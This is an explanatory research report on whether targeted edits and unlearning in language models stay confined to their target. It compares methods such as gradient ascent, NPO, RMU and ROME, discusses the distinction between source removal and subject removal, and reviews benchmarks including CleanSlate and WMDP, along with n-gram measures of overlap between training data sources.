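# Whether targeted model edits stay localised when training data sources overlap

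## What does it mean for a model edit to stay localised?

Model editing changes how a trained language model behaves on one chosen target, such as a book, a news archive, a single fact or a dangerous skill, without retraining the model from scratch. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, and each passage in its training data slightly adjusts the same set of parameters. The model therefore has no separate file for each document that a developer could delete, and an edit aimed at one document may change what the model does with others. An edit stays localised when its effects stop at the target. The demand for such edits comes mostly from privacy law, copyright suits, and developers who do not want a public model to give out dangerous knowledge.

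Suppose a newspaper asks a developer to remove the effect of one article about an earthquake in Tokyo that Wikipedia also describes. *DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for this situation, pairs two such accounts. The newspaper's sentence is "A 6.2 magnitude earthquake struck Tokyo on Monday", while Wikipedia's describes a strong tremor shaking the Japanese capital at the start of the week. After the edit, the model should no longer reproduce the newspaper's wording, but it should still answer that an earthquake hit Tokyo, because Wikipedia supports that answer. The magnitude is less clear. Jeung and colleagues count it among the shared facts, but their Wikipedia sentence contains only the word "strong", so on these two sentences alone, 6.2 comes from the newspaper and should be removed.

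A source is a named part of the training data, such as a book, website or article, and a corpus is a large source or a collection of sources. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) split the whole training set into sources that share no documents. A source can be as small as one document or as large as a publisher's output. Two such sources can still repeat each other's content. In their running example, the New York Times demands the removal of its investigation into companies that broke environmental rules. The model should lose the names of whistleblowers that appeared only in that investigation, but keep what it learned about environmental regulation from other text.

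An edit is a change to a trained model meant to alter its behaviour on one target. The forget set is the text whose effect the edit should remove, and the retain set is the text on which behaviour should stay the same. Spillover is a change in the model's behaviour on text that the edit did not target. Researchers choose the retain set, and a narrow choice can hide spillover. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports a test on the Challenger space shuttle disaster with a small Llama model. The edited models seemed to forget and retain well on an older evaluation, which took its retention questions from the set used to train the edit. New questions, ranging from the disaster to distant topics, showed incomplete forgetting and considerable losses elsewhere.

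### Ways of editing a model

The simplest unlearning method is gradient ascent. Training lowers a model's prediction loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the text that actually comes next. Gradient ascent raises that loss on the forget set $D_f$, which amounts to minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

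where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to the continuation $y$ after the prompt $x$. The logarithm has no lower limit, so the procedure has no natural stopping point. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, ran it on TOFU, a benchmark of invented author biographies, and saw what they call catastrophic collapse: the model's general performance soon dropped to zero and its output turned to gibberish. They put this down to the size of the steps. An example that the model has already lost goes on moving the parameters about as hard as before.

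Their remedy, negative preference optimisation (NPO), compares the model under edit with a frozen copy from before the edit, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Here $\beta$ is a positive constant and $r$ is the ratio of the two probabilities. The gradient of the loss is the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight, $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. The weight equals 1 at the start, when $r=1$, and shrinks towards 0 as the text becomes improbable, so an example has little effect on training once the model has forgotten it. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the weight approaches 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. On TOFU, NPO gave reasonable results with half the training data in the forget set, while earlier methods already had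 trouble with a tenth.

Developers usually add a retain loss to either method, most simply the ordinary prediction loss on the retain set. In the earthquake case, if the retain set includes Wikipedia's account, the retain loss raises the probability of the shared fact while the other loss lowers it, and the outcome depends on their weights. If the retain set omits that account, no term in the objective directly preserves the fact.

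Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on activations, the vectors of numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. Huu-Tien, Thanh-Tung and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, write its loss as

$$\alpha_f\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f}\lVert z_\theta(x)-c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha_r\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_r}\lVert z_\theta(x)-z_{\text{ref}}(x)\rVert^2$$

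where $z_\theta(x)$ is the activation at one chosen layer, $z_{\text{ref}}(x)$ the activation in the original model, $u$ a fixed random direction, $c$ a scale, and $\alpha_f$ and $\alpha_r$ the weights of the two terms. Text from the forget set ends up at a meaningless point in the activation space, and text from the retain set $D_r$ stays where it was. The choice of destination has effects of its own. Huu-Tien, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forgetting*, used a direction associated with truthful answers in place of the random one. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common falsehoods, then rose from 39.0% to 44.9% in the seven-billion-parameter model Zephyr, although the unlearning targets were hazardous biology and computer security. A random direction left it at 38.4%.

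Locate-and-edit methods change single facts by finding the weights that seem to carry them. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, illustrate theirs, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), by moving Seattle's Space Needle to Paris. ROME treats the weight matrix $W$ of one middle layer as a lookup table, in which a key vector $k_*$ stands for the subject and a value vector $v_*$ for its new property. The update is

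$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

with $C$ a measure, estimated from Wikipedia text, of how keys usually vary together. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ returns exactly $v_*$. Multiplying it by some other key $k$ gives the old output plus $\Lambda\,(k_*^{T}C^{-1}k)$, a shift that vanishes for keys unrelated to $k_*$ and grows for keys that resemble it. The design limits damage only as far as the keys of different subjects differ. Meng and colleagues score an edit on three tests: whether the new answer appears, whether it survives a paraphrase of the question, and whether an unrelated fact stays intact.

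A model that gives the new answer after an edit may still store the old one. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) trained a single on-off mask over the weights that ROME had changed in GPT-2 XL. Switching off a tenth of those weights made the model rank the original fact above the new one again in 82% of edits not used to train the mask. They interpret this to mean that ROME suppresses the old fact without removing it.

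Narrow fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small set of examples of one kind. To change a fact, it minimises $-\log P(o^* \mid x)$, where $x$ is the prompt and $o^*$ is the new answer. Meng and colleagues used this as a baseline, and it installed the new answer in 99.6% of cases, compared with 99.8% for ROME. Fine-tuning can also be used to make a model forget a target, by training it on examples that pair questions about the target with "I don't know" or with invented but plausible details.

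Clamping changes a model's activations while it runs and leaves its parameters alone. It relies on a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite the activations as a few active features out of many thousands. Each feature is a direction that responds to some recognisable property of text. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) picked features that fire on biology and reset each one to a fixed negative value wherever it fired. One of them responded to natural selection, mutation and fitness. Setting it to zero had no noticeable effect, but at around −18 to −20 the model switched from the right answer to a wrong one, with a probability above 0.99, on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. The same feature also fired, more weakly, on ordinary web text about adaptation and survival, so clamping it changes the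 model's activations on that text too.

### Four kinds of overlap

Sources can share copied text. For example, dozens of newspapers print the same news agency story, and reviews quote passages from novels. Deleting one copy from the training data leaves the others.

Sources can also state the same fact in different words, as the newspaper and Wikipedia do with the earthquake. A search for matching strings will miss this overlap, but a model trained on either account may answer the same question.

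Sharing a subject is a looser kind of overlap. An earthquake report and a geology textbook may share no sentences or specific facts, but the textbook can still make some of the report's contents easy to guess.

Lastly, two texts with nothing visible in common can use the same internal features. A network that has to represent more features than it has dimensions stores them as overlapping directions, which is known as superposition. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) counts two named entities as superposed when their internal representations align beyond a threshold in at least one layer. An update that moves one also moves the other. How much of an update carries over can vary a great deal with the form of the facts. *RepSelect* (2026) reports 84% transfer of an unlearning update between facts about capital cities, but only 7 to 10% overlap with facts such as "water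 contains hydrogen".

A model trained without the target article would still learn from any copies, paraphrases and related writing left in the training data. Shared features are a property of the trained model, and they can link two texts even if the model would have learned each one perfectly well without the other. When the aim is to remove one source, spillover that occurs only through shared features is therefore nearly always damage.

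### Removing a source and removing a subject

How much an edit should remove depends on what the person requesting it wants gone. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) makes this point using a standard distinction in machine learning. Training reduces a model's error on a finite set of examples, while learning also reduces its error on new examples of the same sort. In the paper's terms, reversing training is "untraining" and reversing learning is "unlearning". More plainly, untraining is source removal, which undoes the effect of particular documents, and unlearning is subject removal, which undoes everything the model learned about a topic or behaviour, whichever documents it came from.

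Each job is judged against its own reference model, which is trained from scratch on reduced data. Let $T(D)$ be the model that a training procedure $T$ produces from the data $D$, and let $S$ be the forget set. For source removal, the reference is $T(D \setminus S)$, which was not trained on the documents in $S$. For subject removal, $S$ is only a representative part of $S^{\text{full}}$, the set of all training examples of the subject, and the reference is $T(D \setminus S^{\text{full}})$. If the forget set contains every example of the subject, the two jobs are the same.

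Two training runs on identical data end in different parameters, because the starting values and the order of the examples are random, so the comparison is between distributions of models. The usual formal standard comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much a computation may reveal about any one record. If $U$ is the edited model, then for every set $R$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[T(D\setminus S)\in R]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[U\in R]+\delta$$

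and the same holds with the two models exchanged. Take $R$ to be all the models that answer a question about the earthquake correctly. The condition then requires edited and retrained models to answer it correctly about equally often, within the tolerances $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. Nothing in it requires the edited model to fail.

How far a retrained model differs from the original depends on what the removed examples contributed. Triantafillou and colleagues use two quantities to describe this. The memorisation score, from Feldman (2020), measures how much the presence of an example in training helps the model with that same example:

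$$\text{mem}(T,D,i)=\Pr_{f\sim T(D)}[f(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{f\sim T(D\setminus\{x_i\})}[f(x_i)=y_i]$$

In words, it is the chance that a model $f$ gives the recorded answer $y_i$ to the input $x_i$ when that example was in the training data, minus the chance when it was absent. A photograph of a cat that someone has labelled "chair" scores high, since no model would call it a chair without having met that label in training. Cross-influence, which they take from Kulynych and co-authors (2025), leaves out example $i$ and checks the effect on a different example $j$:

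$$\text{xinf}(T,D,i,j)=\Pr_{f\sim T(D)}[f(x_j)=y_j]-\Pr_{f\sim T(D\setminus\{x_i\})}[f(x_j)=y_j]$$

Both formulas are written for classifiers, and a more general version of the memorisation score covers language models. Computing either one exactly takes many training runs, so researchers use estimates that need less compute, such as influence functions.

The effect of correctly removing a source depends on how much the examples in the forget set influence the model's behaviour on themselves and on other text. If they have little influence on either, the model barely changes. If they influence mainly themselves, the model loses only those examples. If they strongly influence both, even a perfect removal makes the model worse on text outside the forget set. In that case spillover is part of the correct result, and an edit that prevented it would leave some of the source's effect behind.

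If the model would have handled every example in the forget set correctly anyway, because the rest of the data teaches the same thing, source removal requires no change. Subject removal still requires a large one, because its reference model was never trained on the subject. Most work on dangerous knowledge attempts subject removal. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tries to remove an entire field of hazardous knowledge using a limited sample of it, with biology papers as the forget set and no access to the test questions. The method cut Zephyr's accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. It also removed introductory virology, which the researchers wanted to keep. Subject removal can therefore remove too much as well, even though it is meant to remove far more than source removal.

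### A case with two facts

Suppose a newspaper article A and a Wikipedia entry B cover the same earthquake. Both state its magnitude, but only A reports that a station manager stopped fourteen trains. The probabilities of a correct answer below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Model | Station manager (A only) | Magnitude (A and B) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everything | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Retrained without A | 0.05 | 0.90 |
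| Retrained without A and B | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Edited model | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing article A lowers the model's performance by 0.85 on the station manager and 0.05 on the magnitude, so A's sentence about the manager is highly memorised and its sentence about the magnitude hardly at all. Strictly, memorisation and influence scores measure the effect of removing one example at a time. Here the whole article is removed, but the subtraction is the same. If the question about the magnitude is the same for Wikipedia's sentence, A's influence on that sentence is also 0.05.

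The edited model has lost both facts. Compared with the original, its score on the magnitude has dropped by 0.90, and that number alone cannot settle whether the edit worked. It helps to split the change in two:

$$\text{edited}-\text{original}=(\text{reference}-\text{original})+(\text{edited}-\text{reference})$$

The left-hand bracket is the change that a correct removal would cause, and the right-hand one is the error. If the newspaper wanted its article gone, the reference is the model retrained without A, so 0.05 of the 0.90 drop is correct and 0.85 is error. If the developer wanted the whole earthquake gone, the reference is the model retrained without A and B, and the entire drop is correct. An edit that left the magnitude at 0.90 would have no error as source removal but would fall 0.85 short as subject removal. Facts outside the subject, such as Tokyo being the capital of Japan, should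 stay intact in both cases.

Even checking whether an edit removed the target article's facts requires comparison with a model retrained without that article, because a fact stated in only one document may still be guessable from others. Ghosal and colleagues found that some facts appearing in a single Wikipedia article were still answered correctly by a model retrained without it. They call these inferred facts and distinguish them from unique facts, which the retrained model gets wrong. Requiring an edit to remove every fact that appears only in the target article would penalise it for matching the retrained model.

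Spillover should be measured against a stated reference, and some of it is intended. This is clearest in fact editing, where the developer adds new information and expects consequences to follow. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces a benchmark of 5,000 fact edits, each with questions about what else should change and what should not. In one example, the musician Prince is given a new sibling. The edit should carry over to his full name, Prince Roger Nelson, to the reverse statement that Prince is the new person's sibling, and to a question about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. Tyka Nelson should remain his sibling, and his mother should not change. By this standard, an edit that changes only the stated fact is defective. The popular editing methods tested in the paper usually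 changed the stated fact but often failed to produce the consequences.

Triantafillou and colleagues suggest that a fact-edited model could be compared with one trained on the desired facts from the start. They leave the formal definition to later work.

### Disputes about the reference

One objection to separating the two jobs is that the field already does so with the terms "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning". Triantafillou and colleagues reply that nobody has defined these terms, and that it is unclear whether they refer to a procedure or its result. Even to remove a concept, developers feed particular data to an algorithm, and the same procedure may do nothing, remove one document's influence or remove a whole concept. Defining each job by its reference model specifies the result and leaves the procedure open.

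The other objection is that researchers don't need a common vocabulary if every paper states its own problem clearly. Supporters reply that shared definitions would help researchers compare findings and choose suitable tests. Their best evidence is a 2024 study of corrupted training data by Goel and co-authors. Methods designed for cases where developers have found all the corrupted examples failed badly when the forget set held only some of them. The study shows that these are different problems and that success at one is a poor guide to success at the other. It hardly shows that the terms must change, since a paper that names its reference model is equally clear under any label.

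Recent papers use "unlearning" in conflicting ways. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", would reserve the term for matching a model retrained without a precisely specified forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues call this same goal untraining. They use "unlearning" for goals such as removing dangerous knowledge, which Yoon and colleagues would call suppression, editing or alignment. Readers therefore have to check which reference a paper uses before drawing conclusions from the word.

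Yoon and colleagues also consider whether a retrained model is the right standard. A publisher who has won a removal may be dismayed to find the model still answering questions about the article because the facts survive in paraphrases elsewhere. Yoon and colleagues argue that a correctly edited model should keep answering from text the developer may still use. Someone who wants the model to stay silent wants an output policy, and should test for that instead. By the same reasoning, if a retrained model invents a wrong answer because it has lost the evidence for the right one, the edited model should behave the same way. This is persuasive as a definition of source removal, but it does not tell a developer whether the publisher's request calls for source removal or an output policy.

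The more practical complaint is that hardly anyone can afford to retrain a very large model to check one deletion. Yoon and colleagues accept substitutes if the paper states them: a model with only its fine-tuning stage retrained, a smaller model, or a checkpoint saved before training on the disputed data. Among benchmarks, TOFU compares the edited model with a retrained one, while the WMDP questions have no such reference and measure only whether accuracy falls. A low WMDP score is evidence that the model no longer gives the answers, which may be all that a safety team wants, but it is little evidence that the edit stayed localised.

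For subject removal, it is also hard to say what $S^{\text{full}}$ contains. Yoon and colleagues point out that a request to forget Stephen King might mean his biography, his novels, quotations from them, or discussion of the films. Triantafillou and colleagues concede that researchers who work on large pretrained models often do not know which training examples produced a behaviour, and that their forget set may not have been in the training data at all. They exclude general abilities, such as detecting edges in images, from their definition because these have no natural set of examples whose removal would undo them.

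## How widely is one work spread through the training data, and can a search find all of it?

A developer who agrees to remove a song from a model must first choose the text for the forget set. Besides the official lyrics, the training data usually contains many passages that could help the model recite the song, such as fan pages, jokes and reviews that quote a line. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) introduces the term "corpus footprint" for all the passages in the training data that may support a model's reproduction of a work. Its benchmark, CleanSlate, covers 4,616 songs from the Billboard charts of 1970 to 2025 and 50 books, most of them from the free library Project Gutenberg. The paper found that search recovers a good deal of a footprint but not all of it, and that an edit built from the exact text of some works damages the model's recall of others.

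### Counting exact matches

The usual way to measure literal overlap is to count n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words. (Some researchers count tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads.) Take a work $w$ of $m$ words, let $s_{i,n}$ be the exact string of $n$ words starting at word $i$, and let $\text{count}(s)$ be the number of times a string occurs in the corpus. Jha and colleagues define the work's coverage at length $N$ as

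$$\text{cov}_{\ge N}(w)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, i,n:\; n\ge N,\; i\le j<i+n,\; \text{count}(s_{i,n})>0\right]$$

This measure is the fraction of the work's words that lie in a run of at least $N$ words that also occurs in the corpus. The search starts at each word of the work with a five-word run and lengthens it until the corpus has no match. It ignores runs shorter than five words because these recur by coincidence.

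Suppose one document contains words 1 to 6 of a ten-word line, another contains words 4 to 9, and the corpus has no longer match. The line's coverage is then 90% at 5-grams and zero at 7-grams, although neither document contains the whole line. High 5-gram coverage can therefore come from many unrelated documents. Coverage at 25 or 50 words nearly always means that someone copied the text.

Counting strings in trillions of words requires an index. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that follows it. All occurrences of a phrase sit next to each other in this list, so the length of that block is the count. The search time depends on the length of the phrase and hardly at all on the size of the corpus. The full list takes several times as much space as the text, so Xu and colleagues use a compressed version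 from bioinformatics, the FM-index, which keeps only every 32nd entry and recomputes the rest when needed. Their index is 44% the size of the text. They indexed 46 terabytes in 50 days on one machine, and counting a 1,000-byte string in the January 2025 Common Crawl, a 9-terabyte snapshot of the web, takes about eight seconds.

The index stores raw bytes, so a passage must match the query in every character. If a lyrics page breaks a line where the query has a space, or a fan types the chorus in capitals, the search misses that copy.

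### Copies, quotations and older phrases

A well-known song can spread widely through training data, which Jha and colleagues call outward diffusion. They searched for Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up" in Dolmino, a training mix for the Olmo 3 models that includes instruction data, code and synthetic reasoning. Coverage of the song was 94.2% at 5-grams and 56.4% at 25-grams, with matches from at least 147 documents. They found the lyrics in places including a Python file, a Baltimore Sun report on a flash mob, a programming answer that used the lines as filler text, and a restaurant column that worked the chorus into its description of a sandwich. Removing only the lyrics sites would leave all of these in the data.

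New songs spread quickly too. Morgan Wallen's "Smile" came out on 31 December 2024, and the January 2025 Common Crawl already covered all of its lyrics at 50-grams, with some runs occurring more than 10,000 times. A page that prints a chorus four times adds four to these counts.

The median work in the benchmark matched 119 documents in Dolmino, and one matched 45,338. These are minimum figures, because the researchers sampled at most 20 documents for each matching run. Although 98.6% of the works had at least one 5-gram match, that figure means little on its own, since almost any English text shares some five-word phrase with a large corpus.

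Overlap can also run from older text into a new work, which Jha and colleagues call inward diffusion. "Red Terror" by The Weeknd came out after the Dolmino data ended, but 7-gram matches in that data cover about 20% of the song because it quotes a poem from 1910. Other songs released after the cutoff matched religious texts, forum posts and reviews. If a later model trains on both the song and the poem, correctly removing the song as a source should leave the quoted lines intact. A developer who put every matching passage in the forget set would also be trying to remove the poem.

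Some benchmark designers avoid the problem by inventing the text to be forgotten. *LUME* (2025), an unlearning benchmark, uses machine-written short novels. It notes that an earlier benchmark used the Harry Potter books as its forget set, although similar content may appear in Wikipedia and on social media. Nobody has quoted the invented stories on the web, so their text has not spread to other sources. They may still contain stock phrases that the model learned elsewhere.

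### Text that a model can complete without a copy

Finding and deleting every exact copy of a text does not always stop a model from reproducing it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They gave a model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded when it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 sequences. The researchers then deleted all exact copies of these sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed up to 40% of them.

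Every surviving sequence that was checked had near-copies in the data. Many were templates. For instance, a genealogy site has the question "Where did the Irish McSweeney family come from?" on one page and the same question about the Ragsdales on another, so a model trained on one page can complete the other.

Liu and colleagues also tried stricter filters, which deleted any 50-token window that shared a shorter run of tokens with one of the sequences. With runs of five tokens, only about 1% of the sequences survived, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. But this filter removed 31% of the training data, compared with 0.05% for exact deletion. Filtering out a single song would remove far less data, because this filter covered more than 100,000 sequences.

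The 40% figure probably overstates the problem for songs and novels, because boilerplate tends to appear at the start of a document and is easy to complete from similar pages. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated the experiment's design on a one-billion-parameter Olmo model, also found software licences and other standard text among the memorised sequences. The original experiment still shows that the retrained reference may recite text whose exact copies are gone. When it does, an edited model that recites the same text has not failed at source removal.

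Earlier work found the same weakness in string counts. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) examined sequences that a 6.9-billion-parameter model could recite although they seemed rare in its training data. They manually classified 54% as templates, 21% as variants that differed in spacing, punctuation or wording, 17% as patterns such as numbered lists, and 8% as combinations of frequent phrases. Either the count had missed related copies, or the model could already produce the sequence before training on it. Jha and colleagues found an example of the second case. Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-32B were trained before The Weeknd's "Drive" came out, but they give high probability to parts of it because its chorus repeats itself and the prompt already contains most of the answer.

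Altered copies also make a sequence easier to detect. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) measured how well an observer could tell whether a made-up sequence had been planted in the training data, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The score was 0.59 for one copy, 0.90 for ten exact copies, and 0.68 for ten altered copies, each with about a third of its tokens replaced.

Liu and colleagues deliberately scrambled recent texts, including an excerpt from a New York Times article about the sprinter Noah Lyles, and fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 scrambled versions of a text. Even a model with half a billion parameters could reproduce its target text when up to half of the tokens had been replaced at random. Models also generally learned the text when letters were randomly switched between upper and lower case, but mostly failed to learn it from short chunks placed among random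 tokens. An ordinary training set is unlikely to contain 2,000 scrambled copies of one article, so the result is more relevant to deliberate evasion than to normal data.

Literal matching therefore misses changes of format, near-copies, paraphrases and translations. It also can't show whether a passage taught the model any of the song it matches. Influence estimates, the main alternative to search, are meant to measure that effect, but Jha and colleagues regard their use on trillion-token corpora as an open problem.

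### Suppressing fifty works

CleanSlate tests what happens when a developer turns a request into a forget set and edits the model with it. Jha and colleagues judge the edit by what the model can still recite verbatim. They slide a window along each work, give the model 100 characters, and compute the probability that it produces the next 100 exactly. A window is extractable if that probability is at least 0.001. For each of six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, they drew 50 works with at least 5% of their windows extractable, except for Olmo-3-7B, which had only 38 such works. The edit should make these works unextractable and leave the model's recall of all other works unchanged.

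The study used two kinds of forget set. The first came from searches with either Infini-gram mini, which covered only Dolmino, or BM25, which covered both Dolmino and a larger sample of pretraining text. BM25 is a standard method that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight. The second kind contained the exact test passages of the 50 works. A real developer would not know the test in advance, but this set shows what an edit can do when finding the text is not a problem. The retain set was always the same 1,646 passages from Wikipedia.

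The first comparison used SimNPO, a variant of NPO that does not compare the model with its frozen original. When the forget set held the exact passages, the average number of extractable windows across the six models fell by 99.4% in the requested works and by 86.3% in works that nobody had asked to suppress. The three forget sets built by search reduced the number by only 21 to 22% in the requested works and by 23 to 26% in the others, so on average they suppressed the other works slightly more than the requested ones.

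Before the edit, Llama-3.1-8B had 599 extractable windows in its 50 requested works and 11,130 in the thousands of other works. After the edit with exact passages, it had none in either group.

The forget sets also differed in size, which may make search look worse than it is. For Olmo-3-32B, search produced between about 2,700 and 6,400 passages, while the exact set had 67,323. Because the number of passes over the data was fixed, a larger set meant more updates to the model. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because for Llama-3.1-8B the exact set was only a third larger than the set that BM25 found in Dolmino, and suppression of the requested works rose from 16.7% to 100%.

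The editing method mattered at least as much as the text chosen. Jha and colleagues tested SimNPO, RMU and UNDIAL on the same forget sets. UNDIAL trains the model to imitate a frozen copy of itself whose score for the correct next token has been lowered. The table shows the average percentage fall in extractable windows for three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-8B), first in the requested works and then in the others.

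| Forget set | SimNPO | UNDIAL | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, pretraining sample | 10.5 / 18.7 | 98.2 / 83.5 | 32.8 / 35.5 |
| BM25, Dolmino | 6.8 / 20.1 | 92.9 / 86.5 | 37.4 / 48.2 |
| Infini-gram mini, Dolmino | 7.9 / 20.6 | 84.5 / 79.0 | 34.8 / 44.3 |
| Exact test passages | 100.0 / 84.9 | 100.0 / 84.1 | 67.5 / 66.1 |

Using the same passages from the pretraining sample, the methods suppressed the requested works by 10.5%, 98.2% or 32.8%. Weak suppression under SimNPO therefore does not prove that the search found the wrong text. No combination in the table was selective, because each one that removed most of the extractable text from the requested works also removed most of it from the others.

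The 32.8% average for RMU combines a 97.0% fall for Llama with almost no change for the other two models. Llama also stopped working properly. Its score on a set of hard reasoning tasks dropped from 64.6% to about zero, and its score on school mathematics dropped from 50.6% to about 2%, so it did not forget the 50 works in any useful sense.

UNDIAL harmed general ability much less than SimNPO did. With the exact passages, its average change across six ability tests was +0.1 percentage points, against −5.1 for SimNPO on the same three models. But the two methods affected the other works almost equally, so a developer who checked only general benchmarks would miss UNDIAL's spillover.

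Jha and colleagues also asked the edited models 12,088 questions about the contents of the works, such as where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep. Before any edit, the six models answered between 22% and 35% correctly. Editing with SimNPO and the exact passages lowered accuracy by 6.5 points on average. Qwen3-8B lost 21.9 points, and no other model lost more than 6.1. Most of the models thus kept much of their information about the works but lost the ability to recite them. This is roughly what a copyright holder would want for the 50 works, but it would be undesirable for the rest.

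### Does shared text explain the damage?

Jha and colleagues link the loss in other works to shared corpus support. In their account, songs draw on many of the same phrases and sources, so suppressing the text behind one song weakens others. Their main evidence is the spread of footprints and plots for individual works. In the choruses of "Never Gonna Give You Up" and "Rocket Man", models most readily recite the words with the most matches in the corpus. They treat the plots as a diagnostic and do not claim that the matching documents caused the recitation.

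The plots compare a work with the corpus, but the explanation depends on overlap between individual works. Testing it would require measuring how much text each unrequested work shares with the forget set and checking whether works with more overlap lost more, which Jha and colleagues do not report. The size of the effect also makes the explanation hard to accept as it stands. The 50 requested works are about 1% of the collection, yet SimNPO and UNDIAL removed four fifths or more of the extractable text in the other works. Shared phrases could account for that only if nearly all the extractable text overlapped with those 50 works.

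A general loss of verbatim recall would produce the same numbers without any textual overlap, and there is evidence that one can happen. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) edited a seven-billion-parameter Olmo model without targeting any particular text. They ranked directions in some of its weight matrices by how strongly the prediction loss depends on them, averaged over a broad sample of text. Directions that many texts use rank high, while those that matter for only a few memorised passages rank low because their effects are small in the average. The researchers then removed the low-ranking directions from three layers.

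The edited model recited 3.4% of a set of memorised training passages and 16.1% of a set of historical quotations, down from 99.9% for both. It scored between 95% and 106% of the original model's score on logical reasoning tasks, between 74% and 86% on answering factual questions from memory, and between 66% and 74% on arithmetic. An edit can therefore remove most recall across unrelated texts while leaving much of the model's ability intact.

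Merullo and colleagues also tested a baseline closer to CleanSlate, BalancedSubnet, which switches off individual weights to raise the loss on a forget set of memorised passages while keeping it low on ordinary text. The model's recall of the historical quotations, which were not in the forget set, fell from 99.9% to 60.0%. A targeted edit can therefore weaken recall of text outside its target, though the drop here was much smaller than in most of CleanSlate's successful edits.

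Some of CleanSlate's results fit this reading. When Jha and colleagues doubled the request to 100 works and edited Llama-3.1-8B with SimNPO and the exact passages, other works lost 99.4% of their extractable windows, while the average score on the ability tests fell by only 1.5 points. The choice of retain set could have contributed, since Wikipedia text does little to protect the recall of lyrics or novels. Nearly all the works in the benchmark are songs, so the models may simply have learned not to continue lyrics.

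Huang and colleagues give a reason to expect side effects from suppressing recitation, whichever account is right. They planted new sequences in a model's training data and concluded that recitation relies on the model's general language ability, with only some of the words depending directly on the memorised prompt. They expected any attempt to suppress recitation to reduce the model's quality. Merullo and colleagues' results suggest that some abilities decline more than others, and that reasoning can avoid most of the damage.

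If shared text causes the loss, choosing passages unique to the target should reduce it. If the edit weakens recall in general, choosing different passages won't help much, and the developer would do better to add other memorised works to the retain set or change the method. CleanSlate cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the evidence so far fits a general loss of recall at least as well as shared text. Experiments that measure how damage varies with text similarity come later in this report.

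### Overlap in the WMDP benchmark

The WMDP benchmark of hazardous knowledge raises a similar problem in a different setting. Its biology forget set consists of the papers that its makers used to write the test questions, and its retain set of papers from general biology, chosen to avoid the forget papers and certain keywords. The two computer security sets both come from GitHub, through different keyword searches. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, measured how much text the sets share. For a retain document of $k$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_k$, their overlap score is

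$$\frac{1}{|D_f|}\,\frac{1}{k-n+1}\sum_{x_F\in D_f}\;\sum_{i=1}^{k-n+1}\mathbb{I}\left[x_{i:i+n-1}\in x_F\right]$$

where $D_f$ is the forget set and $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the run of $n$ tokens occurs in the forget document $x_F$ and 0 otherwise. The score is the share of a retain document's n-grams that also occur in a forget document, averaged over all the forget documents. From 1,000 documents in each set, Dang and colleagues obtained these averages:

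| WMDP sets | Single tokens | Pairs of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 20.8% | 5.5% |
| Computer security | 27.5% | 12.3% |

These numbers are not comparable with CleanSlate's coverage, which counts a phrase as matched if it occurs anywhere in the corpus. Here each match has to occur in one particular document, which makes the score much lower. The units are also so short that any two English documents share some of them, such as "the" and "of the". Dang and colleagues do not give the score for two unrelated sets, so the figures show some overlap, but not whether it is unusually high.

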